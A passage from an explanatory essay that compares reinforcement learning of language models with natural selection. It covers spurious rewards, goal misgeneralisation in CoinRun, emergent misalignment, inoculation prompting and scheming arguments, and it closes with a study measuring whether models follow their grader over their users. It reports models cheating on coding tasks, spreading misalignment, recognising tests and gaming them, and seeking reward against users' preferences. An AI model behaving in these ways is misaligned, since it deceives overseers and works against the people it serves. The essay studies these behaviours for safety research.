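The researchers also tested the value of code without any training, by making models begin their responses with "Let's solve this using Python." Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15 points. Two other Qwen models also improved, but the remaining five models did worse, some by more than 20 points. This is better evidence than the correlation, because the researchers themselves caused the change in method. In another test, only responses without Python could earn a reward. The rule about boxed answers then stopped helping, but the rule that rewarded wrong answers raised the MATH-500 score as much as before. Spurious rewards can therefore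 draw out useful habits other than writing code, and the researchers identified avoiding repetition as one.

Other work also suggests that the starting model was already capable of much of what reward seems to produce. Zhang and Lu (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a small Qwen model with a version improved by reinforcement learning. Forcing the original to begin its answers with "Alright" recovered 35% of the improvement on 120 competition problems. Substituting the trained model's top word choice wherever it differed from the original's, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that training makes the model more likely to solve a problem in a few attempts but narrows the range of problems it can solve in many attempts.

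### How the update could favour old habits

Random rewards are as likely for code as for any other response, so something else must explain why the model wrote more of it. Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the cause, a feature of GRPO that keeps the policy from changing too fast. The algorithm reuses each batch of responses for several updates. In these experiments, clipping took effect once a word's probability had moved more than 20% from its value at the start of the batch. Past that limit, the algorithm ignores pushes that would move the probability further from its starting value but still applies those that would move it back.

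With random rewards, the pushes on a word's probability cancel on average while it stays within the clipping limits. Outside them, only the pushes back towards the starting value remain. This affects likely and unlikely words differently. A word that starts at 85% has an upper limit of 102%, which no probability can reach, so clipping never holds it down but does push it up if it falls below 68%. A word that starts at 2% has an upper limit of 2.4%, so a small rise triggers the downward push. The researchers argue that, over many batches, this makes the model do more of what it already tended to do.

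The same bias has different effects on accuracy in different models. Writing code helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A version of OLMo2 trained on example responses wrote code 98% of the time, but only 21% of its responses with code were correct, compared with 40% of those without. More code would have made it less accurate. The Llama models in these tests wrote no code that the update could amplify.

The researchers tested the explanation by removing clipping in three ways: switching it off, using larger batches for each update, or collecting fewer responses at a time. Each of the last two changes left only one update per set of collected responses, so probabilities could not change before the update and clipping never applied. Without clipping, random rewards produced no reliable gain on average. The runs with clipping switched off varied widely, and some reached high scores. The other two methods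 gave steadier results but made an eighth as many updates, so those runs differed from the clipped ones in more than clipping.

This pattern resembles a distinction that Brandon draws in biology, where theories of selection predict the direction of change and theories of drift predict only its rate. The runs mostly improved with clipping and scattered without it. If clipping is the cause, the usual gain comes from a bias in the update, like the bias term in Frank's formula, rather than from selection by the reward or from drift. Meiotic drive is a similar case in biology, in which a gene spreads by getting into more than the expected share of eggs or sperm, without helping the animals that carry it.

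One could still describe the rise in code as selection by defining a behaviour's fitness as how strongly the whole training process favours it. Clipping then made code fitter, and training did select it. But the claim is no longer about the reward, and if the only evidence that training favours code is that code became more common, the claim is circular in the same way as Spencer's phrase. Defining fitness by reward alone makes the claim easier to refute, and it is false for the coin-toss runs.

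### Disputes about the cause

Whether clipping explains the gains is still disputed. Shao and colleagues first called it a hypothesis and left the exact mechanism to future work, but their February 2026 revision presents it as the explanation. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated an upper bound on the bias from clipping and concluded that it is too small to teach the model anything useful. They found that clipping makes a policy more predictable, which doesn't by itself improve the answers. They suggest instead that random rewards harm a strong model less because it gives fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded. They also report gains in Llama models and in QwQ, another Qwen model, and describe experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes did damage.

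A rival explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training text. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the effects of grader errors, describes an experiment that gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B for only 3.8%. On uncontaminated problems, only correct rewards led to stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch a model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

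The weak results on AIME 2025 fit this account, since no model could have memorised those questions. They also fit Shao and colleagues' account, because new questions may call for knowledge the model doesn't have. Newly computer-generated problems are a better test. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used synthetic arithmetic problems and still found large gains from random rewards in some runs. Their main model came from the OLMo2 family, which had not responded in the earlier experiments. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports gains for a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never wrote code. Contamination may explain much of the effect on MATH-500, but neither it nor a habit of writing code can explain all the gains from random rewards.

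The size of the original effect is also uncertain, because it depends on the model's starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with those in official releases and standardised tests, and argued that there were discrepancies. *Spurious Rewards* itself shows how much the score depends on the prompt. The untrained Qwen model got 49.4% on MATH-500 with its default instructions and 68.8% with a paragraph of meaningless placeholder Latin in front of each problem. This gain of 19.4 points without training is almost as large as the gain from training with coin-toss rewards.

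### What a coin-toss control can establish

The claim that a model reasons better because training rewarded correct answers rules out an equally large improvement from random rewards, so a coin-toss control can test it. The claim passes for OLMo2 on MATH-500, where only correct rewards led to significant gains. It also does fairly well for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, but on MATH-500 the same model gained nearly three quarters as much without correct rewards as with them. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers routinely include such controls.

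The model gained 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones, so a large gain didn't require correct rewards. The 7.7-point difference doesn't measure what correct rewards contributed, because training on them didn't simply add something to the effects of training on random rewards. The model wrote code for 325 of the 500 problems at the start. After 150 steps, it did so for 410 under random rewards but for only 237 under correct ones. Correct rewards had moved it towards plain language and made it better at reasoning that way, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the 29.1 points they caused.

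A single control run is also weak evidence, because runs vary so much. Mao and colleagues trained one version of OLMo2 on prompts in which random strings of text replaced the problem. When the prompts kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the model's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. When the whole prompt was random, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Choosing the best run after training is itself a strong form of selection, but the comparison is still informative, because both conditions had 32 runs and only the one with the instruction produced such a high score.

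### Chance that pushes in one direction

A rise in the average over many runs doesn't rule out drift in a policy, even if drift has no preferred direction. It would rule out drift for a neutral trait in biology, because drift leaves the trait's expected share unchanged. But in a policy, random pushes act on the parameters and can change the probabilities more in one direction than the other.

Take the two-action policy from earlier, with a learning rate of 1, and suppose one action has a probability of 10%. After each sampled action, a coin flip determines whether the update strengthens or weakens that action by the same amount. The average change in the parameter is zero, but the average probability after one step is 10.3%, because an upward step in the parameter adds more to a low probability than an equal downward step removes. If the action starts at 90%, the average falls to 89.7%. Random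 updates therefore move this policy towards even odds on average, even without clipping or any difference in reward between the actions. An average parameter change of zero doesn't guarantee an average change of zero in behaviour, though the effect shrinks with the square of the learning rate and may be tiny in real training.

Test scores can introduce another asymmetry. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so wide random scatter tends to raise the average. In one of the experiments by Mao and colleagues, such a model gained an average of 4.5 points over 16 runs. The best run gained 66.5 points, so the other 15 averaged about 0.4. Researchers can't tell from the average alone whether every run gained modestly or one run was lucky, so they need to report the whole spread.

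### Effects that don't add up

That experiment belonged to a set that separated the starting model from the responses it learned from. Mao and colleagues took two saved versions of the same OLMo2 model, one from the end of its main training on text and one from shortly after it began further training on more selective material. They had each version write responses, assigned random rewards to them, and then trained both versions on both sets. Within each set, the two learners received identical responses and identical rewards. The average gains, in percentage points, were:

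| | Earlier version learns | Later version learns |
|---|---|---|
| From the earlier version's responses | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| From the later version's responses | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The rewards and responses can't explain the difference between the columns, so it must come from the learner. The difference also counts against Chen and colleagues' explanation as a complete account, because the coin rewarded the same number of wrong answers for both learners.

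But we can't use the table to divide the credit between the responses and the learner. Starting from 0.6, changing only the responses adds 2.3 points, and changing only the learner adds 3.9. If the effects were additive, changing both would add 6.2, but it adds 13.1. The value of better responses depends on which model learns from them, so no fixed share of the 13.1 points is due to either one. The same problem would arise in dividing credit between scoring and the starting model. A reward for correct answers may help one model a great deal and another not at all, so we can say how much the reward contributed only for a particular model and comparison.

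Shared parameters cause a further difficulty. Drawing a red ball from the urn doesn't change the other balls, but updating a neural network after one response changes the probabilities of many others, including responses to problems the model has never seen. In the experiment with random text, the model improved at arithmetic although none of its training prompts contained an arithmetic problem. The grader never scored the model's arithmetic, so neither discriminate nor indiscriminate sampling describes the improvement.

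A behaviour can become more common even in a situation where it earns less reward than the alternative. Suppose one parameter controls the same choice in two equally common situations, and the policy starts at 50% in both. One action earns 1 point more than the alternative in the first situation and 0.4 points less in the second. With a learning rate of 1, the average update raises the action's probability to about 51.9% in both. Someone who looked only at the second situation would see the action become more common despite earning less, and might attribute this to drift, but the increase would recur in run after run.

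In reinforcement learning, a model is trained on its own responses, so chance changes in its behaviour affect later selection. Suppose a useful behaviour occurs in 1% of responses, and a lucky update raises this to 2%. If the reward favours the behaviour, the average update towards it nearly doubles. The later rise is due to selection, but chance made it larger and earlier. One can apply Brandon's method to each step by calculating the expected change and counting the rest as drift, but the expected change at every later step depends partly on earlier luck.

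Mao and colleagues broke this loop by fixing the responses in advance, which makes their comparison of learners unusually clean. But in ordinary reinforcement learning the model writes its own responses, and such a model might have gained more or less. To study the loop itself, researchers can save a model partway through training and restart it many times with different seeds. If nearly all the copies develop the behaviour, the model's state at that point, together with the rewards, was enough to make it likely, whereas if only a few do, luck after that point mattered a great deal. Researchers can repeat this from earlier and earlier saves to find when the outcome became likely, and run each set again with coin-toss rewards to find whether it still depended on the reward.

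## Traits that coincide in training: what reward cannot tell apart

Training a model on random rewards can show whether the reward made a difference, but not which feature of the model's behaviour the reward favoured, because features that earn reward often occur together. If the correct answers in training are always the long ones, a grader that rewards correctness gives the same scores as one that rewards length.

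The same problem arises in biology with hearts, which pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Sober imagines a population in which some animals have hearts and others don't. Some generations later they all do, so pumping and thumping have spread equally. Biologists say there was selection *of* both traits, because both spread, but selection *for* pumping alone, because only pumping helped the animals survive. On Sober's definition, there is selection for a trait if and only if having it causes organisms to reproduce more successfully.

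Sober also describes a toy that contains balls of three sizes, each size with its own colour. Inside it are discs whose holes get smaller towards the bottom, so when a child shakes the toy, only the smallest balls, which are all green, reach the bottom. The toy selects for small size and not for greenness, because a small ball painted red would fall just as far.

### An argument against Darwin and Skinner

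The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini think that this distinction causes serious trouble for evolutionary theory. Sober reconstructs the argument of their book roughly as follows, for a trait T and another trait T* that always accompanies it:

1. If there is selection for T but not for T*, then certain claims about what would have happened must be true, such as that T would still have spread if the two had come apart.
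2. Such claims can be true only if selection has intentions, as a breeder does, or if there are laws about which traits selection favours.
3. Natural selection has no mind.
4. There are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends on the animal and its surroundings.
5. So there is never selection for T but not for T*.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini say this misrepresents them. In a reply to critics written for the paperback edition, they accept that one of two coinciding traits may cause an animal's success while the other does nothing, and that scientists can find out which. But they object that the theory of natural selection can't distinguish the two. As they read it, the theory refers only to correlations between traits and success, which are identical when two traits always coincide.

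They contrast this with breeding. Breeders who selected animals for better wool or more milk also got curly tails and floppy ears. We can ask the breeders which traits they were selecting for, but in the wild there is nobody to ask.

The same argument applies to learning. *What Darwin Got Wrong* (Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini, 2010) describes B. F. Skinner's theory and Darwin's as nearly identical. Each has a random generator of behaviours or traits and a filter that keeps some of them. *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution* (Harnad, 2009) gives an example from Fodor's lectures, in which a trainer rewards an animal for choosing a green triangle. The animal may have learned to choose green things, triangles or only green triangles, and the rewards fit all three. Skinner at least proposed laws for how the filter works, such as the law of effect, so Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini call his theory false,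 but they call Darwin's empty because they think it has no such account.

### What the critics answered

Sober replies that selection for a trait is a causal matter, and that scientists routinely separate causes from correlations. Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini agree that someone who wonders whether the whisky or the ice made them tipsy can try each without the other. Biologists can test hearts in much the same way, by seeing how animals fare if their hearts make noise without pumping blood, or pump it silently. If two genes always occur together in the wild, researchers can disable each one separately in the laboratory, and then both.

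He also finds a weakness in the steps about laws. Fisher's model of sex ratios implies that in certain populations, if males are in the majority, there will be selection for producing daughters. This general statement about selection for a trait supports claims about what would have happened. If such a mathematical truth counts as a law, step 4 is false. If laws have to be empirical, step 2 is false, because the model supports those claims without being a law.

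Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that a real law of evolution would be hopelessly complicated. The law of gravity needs only masses and distances, whereas a law about which traits succeed would need a separate entry for every kind of creature and environment. That is a good reason to doubt that one law covers all adaptations, but it doesn't count against a model of sex ratios, which covers many species without listing them.

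Their other objection to the toy is that what a sieve selects for depends on what its user wants. A cook keeps what falls through the sieve, while a gold prospector keeps what stays in it. Sober accepts that what the user wants determines whether a sieve selects for large or small things, but either way it sorts by size and not by colour.

In *It Got Eaten*, a review of the book, Godfrey-Smith describes a predator that catches an animal because the animal's skin colour makes it easy to see. The processes that coloured the skin also coloured an internal organ, but nobody sees the organ, and its colour has nothing to do with the death. The same can be true of a thousand animals, and a thousand such deaths are a case of selection against the skin colour. Nothing else has to detect which colour mattered. Godfrey-Smith thinks that claims about what would have happened merely summarise what biologists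 learned by studying what each trait does.

Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini respond that if "selected for" means "caused success", it is circular to say that a trait caused success because it was selected for. This is true, but biologists usually want to explain why the trait is common today. Saying that it became common because it helped earlier generations survive and their offspring inherited it isn't circular. The same history explains why thumping is common, although thumping never helped anyone survive.

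These replies don't refute the whole argument. When two traits coincide, biologists can't tell from a record of which traits spread which one was responsible, so they have to investigate what the traits do. Harnad calls this perfectly normal science. Selection also can't separate two traits while they always coincide. If they later stop coinciding, what happens depends on how the organism produces them, and past selection may have had no influence on that. This limits forecasts more than explanations. A biologist who wants to know why hearts spread can examine a living animal, but someone who forecasts a model's traits before training has no finished model to examine.

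Asking the breeder is also less useful than Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini suggest. The breeders who ended up with aggressive hens would have said, honestly, that they were selecting for eggs, but bullying also helped a hen get chosen. An AI developer can likewise say what she meant to reward without knowing what the model learned.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration of this in machine learning uses CoinRun, a video game described in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a single coin at the far right, which is the only source of reward. The level ends when the character dies, gets the coin or uses up 1,000 time steps. A program generates as many levels as researchers want, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

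In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then tested them on levels where the coin was placed at random. The agents still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but appears to pursue something other than what the reward specified.

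*CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 200 million time steps. The trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, but an agent that runs right will often bump into the coin on its way, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The 3.63-point difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by calculating how often their agents would have touched an invisible coin. The agents missed the real coin somewhat less often than this implied, so they may have been slightly attracted to it.

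### Did reward select for going right?

Unlike the thumping of a heart, going right helped to cause the reward, because an agent in training had to go right to reach the coin. If the alternative is standing still, the claim that reward selected for going right is true, and it could have been false.

The forecast about moved coins depends on another comparison, between going right and heading for the coin wherever it is. Both policies collect the coin in the training levels, so reward did not favour either. The average update in the formula for the two-action policy is proportional to the difference between the two rewards, which is zero here. Something other than reward must have determined which policy the agents learned.

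The agent probably didn't learn to go right by chance, since Langosco and colleagues report the same behaviour across several random seeds. They point to inductive bias, and expect agents to learn substitutes for the intended goal that use simpler features or give more frequent feedback. Going right fits this description because an agent can do it without recognising a coin.

This explanation can also become circular, if the only evidence that going right is easier to learn is that the agents learned it. Researchers could check by training some agents with coins in random places and others with an invisible reward at the right-hand end. They could then compare how long each group takes to learn. If the agents trained on coins learned just as fast, ease of learning would be a poor explanation.

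Better evidence comes from inside the agents. Each had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, which estimated how much reward was still to come and so guided the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference. To find out whether the actor was also aiming for the wall, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agents reached it 114 times and kept going through it every time. So the actor had learned to go right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall. Both had learned from the same levels and rewards, so the reward can't explain the difference.

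Another experiment resembles the green triangle puzzle. Researchers trained agents to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 trials, excluding those where the red line was in the way, the agents chose the gem 89% of the time. The reward had been equally consistent with colour and shape, and these agents generalised by colour. A network with a different inductive bias might have chosen the line.

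The traits need not coincide perfectly. In a game with keys and chests, agents earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Training did select for collecting keys, in Sober's sense, because picking up a key led to reward. But the developers still got behaviour they didn't want once keys became plentiful.

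### Moving the coin in a few levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in only 2% of levels made the agents much better at getting moved coins, and doing it in more levels helped further.

A rough calculation shows how such a small share could matter. Suppose that getting the coin is worth 1, that a coin-seeking policy always gets it, and that a policy of going right gets a randomly placed coin 55% of the time. If 2% of levels have randomly placed coins, the coin-seeking policy earns an average of 0.009 more per level (0.02 × 0.45). In the two-action formula with a learning rate of 1, coin-seeking then takes about 3,000 average updates to rise from 10% to 90%. If every level has a randomly placed coin, it takes about 60. If no level has one, coin-seeking doesn't rise at all.

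In this simple model, the trait that earns more reward eventually prevails, however small the difference, but real networks are less predictable. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze, and the agents kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. Looking for the cheese now earned more reward, but the agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents could find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level.

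A developer therefore can't work out from the reward function how much variety is enough. She can predict that reward won't favour either of two policies that get the same reward in every training level. To predict which one an agent will learn, she needs evidence about that kind of network in that kind of game.

### The same cheating under different instructions

Language models learn which kinds of character tend to behave in which ways before reinforcement learning begins. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without warning the user also gave harmful or deceptive answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes related work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who used reinforcement learning of the kind Anthropic uses for its products.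 Their models learned to cheat on coding tasks and also became misaligned in other situations.

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling the models during training that such cheating was allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90%, and Anthropic has begun to use the method in training its Claude models. In this method, called inoculation prompting, researchers add to the training prompts an instruction that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, and leave it out when the model is in use.

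We can understand this result in terms of coinciding traits. When a model cheats without permission, it scores well and also does something its user wouldn't want. If the instructions permit cheating, the model can score well the same way without going against anyone's wishes. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the permission breaks a link between cheating and misalignment that the model learned from its earlier training on text.

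The grader rewards cheating with or without the permission, so someone who predicts a model's character from the reward alone has to make the same prediction in both cases. That prediction must be badly wrong in at least one of them. The comparison is not perfectly controlled, though, because a model in reinforcement learning writes its own responses, and the permission may also have changed what it did during training.

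Supervised fine-tuning avoids this problem because the researchers supply the responses and can keep them identical while changing only the prompt. It uses no reward, but the question of which trait the model learns is the same.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on maths answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model learned both of these harmless traits and carried them over to ordinary conversation. When the training prompts included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model replied in English without that instruction, but still often used capitals. When the training prompts asked for capitals instead, the trained model replied in Spanish without that instruction and almost never used capitals. Every training answer contained both traits, and the training prompt determined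 which one the model kept.

The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Telling models during training that they were malicious assistants greatly reduced the misalignment caused by training on three sets of examples: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and harmless expressions of unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow habit in each set.

A separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in four other settings. In one, a small model learned from conversations in which a user proposed a solution to a maths problem and the model praised and confirmed it. The user was always right, so agreeing with the user coincided with being correct. Afterwards the model tended to confirm wrong solutions as well. It did so less if the training prompts had told it that the user's solution was correct, which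 gave it another reason to agree.

In another setting, every solution in the training data was a cheat that passed a visible test and failed on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than it had before training. Wichers and colleagues suggest that it learned useful skills from the cheats, such as writing valid code and following instructions, without learning to cheat unasked.

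### Pressure that depends on the prompt

Tan and colleagues explain inoculation in terms of optimisation pressure. They argue that if the prompt already makes a trait likely, the training data is less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model as a whole.

A simple case shows what this could mean. Suppose a single parameter θ sets the probability *p* that the model answers in Spanish, in the same way as in the two-action policy, and all the training responses are in Spanish. Supervised training raises log *p*, and the push on the parameter is

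d log *p*/dθ = 1 − *p*

If the model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time, the push towards Spanish is 0.99. If an instruction raises that rate to 99%, the push falls to 0.01. The instruction doesn't mention capitals, so the push towards capitals doesn't change.

Pressure in this sense meets the independence test, because researchers can measure *p* under each prompt before training. The explanation implies that a prompt will inoculate well if it strongly elicits the trait from the untrained model, and badly if it doesn't.

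Two results from Tan and colleagues are good evidence that inoculation depends on what a prompt means to the model and not on its wording. In the first, a prompt about faulty code worked, but a closely worded placebo that didn't mention any faults did not. In the second, they taught a model to write in capitals under one name and in Spanish under another. Prompts that relied on these associations worked as inoculations only after the model had learned them.

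Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt elicited the unwanted behaviour before training, and compared this with how well it inoculated. The correlations in four cases were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90, so elicitation accounted for between about a third and four fifths of the variation in inoculation. In a fifth case, none of the prompts made the model cheat before training, yet they reduced cheating afterwards. Wichers and colleagues think this model had not yet learned to follow instructions. If it learned to during training, the prompts might have begun to elicit cheating early in the run, which researchers could check by repeating the measurement during training. Until someone does, this case counts against the simple explanation that prompts inoculate to the extent that they elicit the behaviour before training.

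Small differences in wording also mattered more than the explanation would suggest. In the experiment on agreeing with users, an instruction to "behave" as if the user's solution was correct worked much better than one to "respond" as if it was.

### Misalignment that waits for a cue

If a model rarely misbehaves without the training prompt, it may not have acquired the tendency, or it may have acquired it only for situations that resemble training. These explanations predict different behaviour if cues from training return, just as an agent that learned to go right and one that learned to seek the coin would behave differently if the coin moved.

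Dubiński and colleagues found that much of the misalignment returned when they reintroduced the cues. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code, with an instruction that described the model as malicious. The trained model later gave misaligned answers even under some harmless instructions, such as one to be honest and direct. The same instructions did not cause misaligned answers in the original model or in one trained on secure code.

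In another experiment, they trained models on a small set of answers that matched the biography of a notorious dictator, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. They discarded one of the ten models because the inoculation had failed. Most of the other nine rarely or never claimed to be the dictator when prompted without the instruction, but did so nearly every time when prompted with it. Models trained without the instruction made the claim 31% of the time. Instructions with the opposite meaning, such as never to adopt unexpected characters, could also bring the persona back.

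These experiments trained the model on responses that it had not written and that contained no reasoning, unlike the reinforcement learning of MacDiarmid and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues tested both differences with false answers to trivia questions. When the training instruction was present, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned replies 11.6% of the time after training on its own false answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. A DeepSeek model also gave fewer misaligned replies after training on its own answers, but a Qwen model did not.

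Adding the reasoning behind each answer to the training data reduced the rate for the DeepSeek model from 18.4% to 3.1%. Keeping only the empty markers where the reasoning had been reduced it to 6.3%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation because it explains why the model is giving a false answer, but about four fifths of the reduction occurred without the model learning from any reasoning.

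They also suggest that inoculation works less well for behaviour that the model already associates strongly with misalignment, which would explain why it did better against cheating on code. As evidence, they note that inoculation failed worst for the dictator, less badly for insecure code and least for false trivia. But this ordering mixes two measures, because the dictator's figure of nearly 100% is how often the model gave his name, while the other two are rates of misaligned answers. The models with the dictator's persona gave misaligned answers 13% of the time under the training instruction, well below the 31% that Dubiński and colleagues give as the highest rate for insecure code. To test the idea, researchers would have to measure how strongly the model associates each behaviour with misalignment before training, and then use the same questions for every behaviour.

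Methods other than inoculation also leave such a residue. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when researchers asked it to format its answers like code. After MacDiarmid and colleagues gave their cheating models safety training on chat-like prompts, misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the models carried out tasks on their own.

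Researchers can look for this kind of hidden tendency by adding features of the training situation back into the test one at a time, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin and the wall. This is easier in a game, where researchers know what coincided with the reward. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know what was in the misaligned training data is unlikely to guess which cues to try.

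## Whether reinforcement learning makes models seek reward

Moving the coin in CoinRun showed that the agents had not learned to seek it. Changing the training tasks can't expose reward-seeking in the same way, because a model that seeks reward would also do well on the new tasks, as long as it could tell what the grader wanted. The main reason to expect reward-seeking is also that it works across tasks. Working out what the grader wants can increase a model's reward on almost any task, whereas learning to skip difficult tests helps only on tasks that have them. If this reasoning is right, more reinforcement learning should produce more reward-seeking.

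The rival view, based on Alex Turner's argument that reward shapes a policy without becoming its goal, is that training strengthens many separate habits. A model would write tidy code because tidy code earned reward in the past, and it would continue even if it learned that its grader now preferred something else. Both views can explain any high score, but they differ on what a model does when its beliefs about the grader change, and on whether it becomes more sensitive to those beliefs during training.

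### Counting the motives that fit

Some people have tried to predict a model's motives by counting the possible motives that would lead it to score well in training. Joe Carlsmith sets out this argument in a 2023 report on "schemers", models that do well in training in order to gain power later. Suppose that developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that specifically wants gold coins will score well, and so will one that specifically wants reward. But a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since collecting coins now might help it pursue that goal later. On this argument, training will probably produce a schemer, because there are more possible schemers than other high-scoring models. By the same reasoning, a model is unlikely to want reward for its own sake, because that is one goal among a great many.

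Carlsmith doubts this strict version of the argument because it treats every high-scoring model as equally likely, although training may favour some kinds over others. He compares it to guessing where someone will eat in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. The chance of a Chinese meal is 91% if every restaurant is equally likely, but 50% if the two cuisines are equally likely. We can't choose between these assumptions by counting restaurants. He also notes that there may be infinitely many possible goals, in which case we need a measure (a rule that assigns a probability to each set of goals) instead of a count.

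Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers' goals for every other goal, as Carlsmith imagines, the ratio might not matter. If each step of gradient descent can at least halve the range of goals, 100 steps would be enough to overcome this ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million. But if both kinds of model score equally well and inductive bias doesn't favour either, more steps won't change the ratio.

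Critics reply that the same kind of argument would prove that neural networks can't generalise. In one experiment, researchers trained networks to add pairs of four-digit numbers, using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, so a function chosen at random from those that fit the examples would get only about 5,000 of the remaining pairs right. Yet the trained networks generalised to pairs they hadn't seen.

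Some defenders answer that the critics should have counted the programs a network might implement, giving shorter programs more weight. Suppose that one goal takes 10 bits to describe, a thousand others take 25 bits each, and every extra bit halves a goal's probability. The short goal is then about 33 times as likely as all the others together. This measure could explain why networks generalise, but the critics see no reason to think neural networks follow it. One defender would prefer to count settings of a network's parameters, but says nobody yet understands them well enough.

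Counting the possible motives therefore yields no prediction without a measure of how likely each one is, and the prediction then depends on that measure. The addition example shows that such a prediction can fail, since it refutes the measure that treats all functions that fit the examples as equally likely. To show that schemers are unlikely, the critics need separate evidence about inductive bias, such as the finding that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change.

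Carlsmith himself relies on a "hazy" version of the argument, which claims only that scheming deserves substantial weight because so many goals would lead to it. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs" (Section 5)*, he asks why we would assume that training had produced a model that doesn't scheme. This is a fair question for anyone confident that models won't scheme. But the hazy version gives no probability, so it is hard to say what result would count against it.

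### Changing what a model believes about its grader

When a grader rewards exactly what the developers intended, a model that seeks reward behaves just like one that wants to do what they intended. One way to tell them apart is to say in the prompt that the grader rewards something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tried this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a joint project of OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. When they asked a version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for an odd number and included a note describing a grader that rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

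But models often recognise such tests. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that, so it passed the test by seeking reward, which the test was meant to detect. Carlsmith had warned that a model might not trust what developers told it about its options, especially if they had deceived it before.

Højmark and colleagues changed a model's beliefs by training it further. They had a language model write memos, news articles and academic papers about an imaginary world in which, for example, OpenAI's graders prefer single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones. They fine-tuned one copy of the original model on about 9,200 of these documents, half about graders and half about users, and a second copy on as many documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies the same programming tasks. The documents never showed an AI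 system acting on the preferences, because the model might simply have imitated that behaviour.

An earlier version of the method used documents that described only one party's preference at a time. It failed because behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Describing two parties with conflicting preferences makes this inference much harder.

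If *R* is the rate at which a copy uses single quotation marks, the measure is

gap = *R*(grader prefers single, users double) − *R*(grader prefers double, users single)

The gap is positive for a model that follows the grader and negative for one that follows the users. A model that writes in its usual style regardless of what the grader rewards has a gap near zero, as the rival view implies. But the gap measures only the relative influence of the grader and the users, so a model influenced equally by both would also have a gap near zero.

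The researchers repeated the procedure with two other style choices, such as whether to build a list in one line or with a loop. They compared four parties in pairs: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which they expected to have little influence. They report most results as log-odds, the logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

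### Testing the method on models with known aims

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party. On short Python tasks, every version favoured the party it had been trained to please. The version trained to please graders favoured them over users by 81 points.

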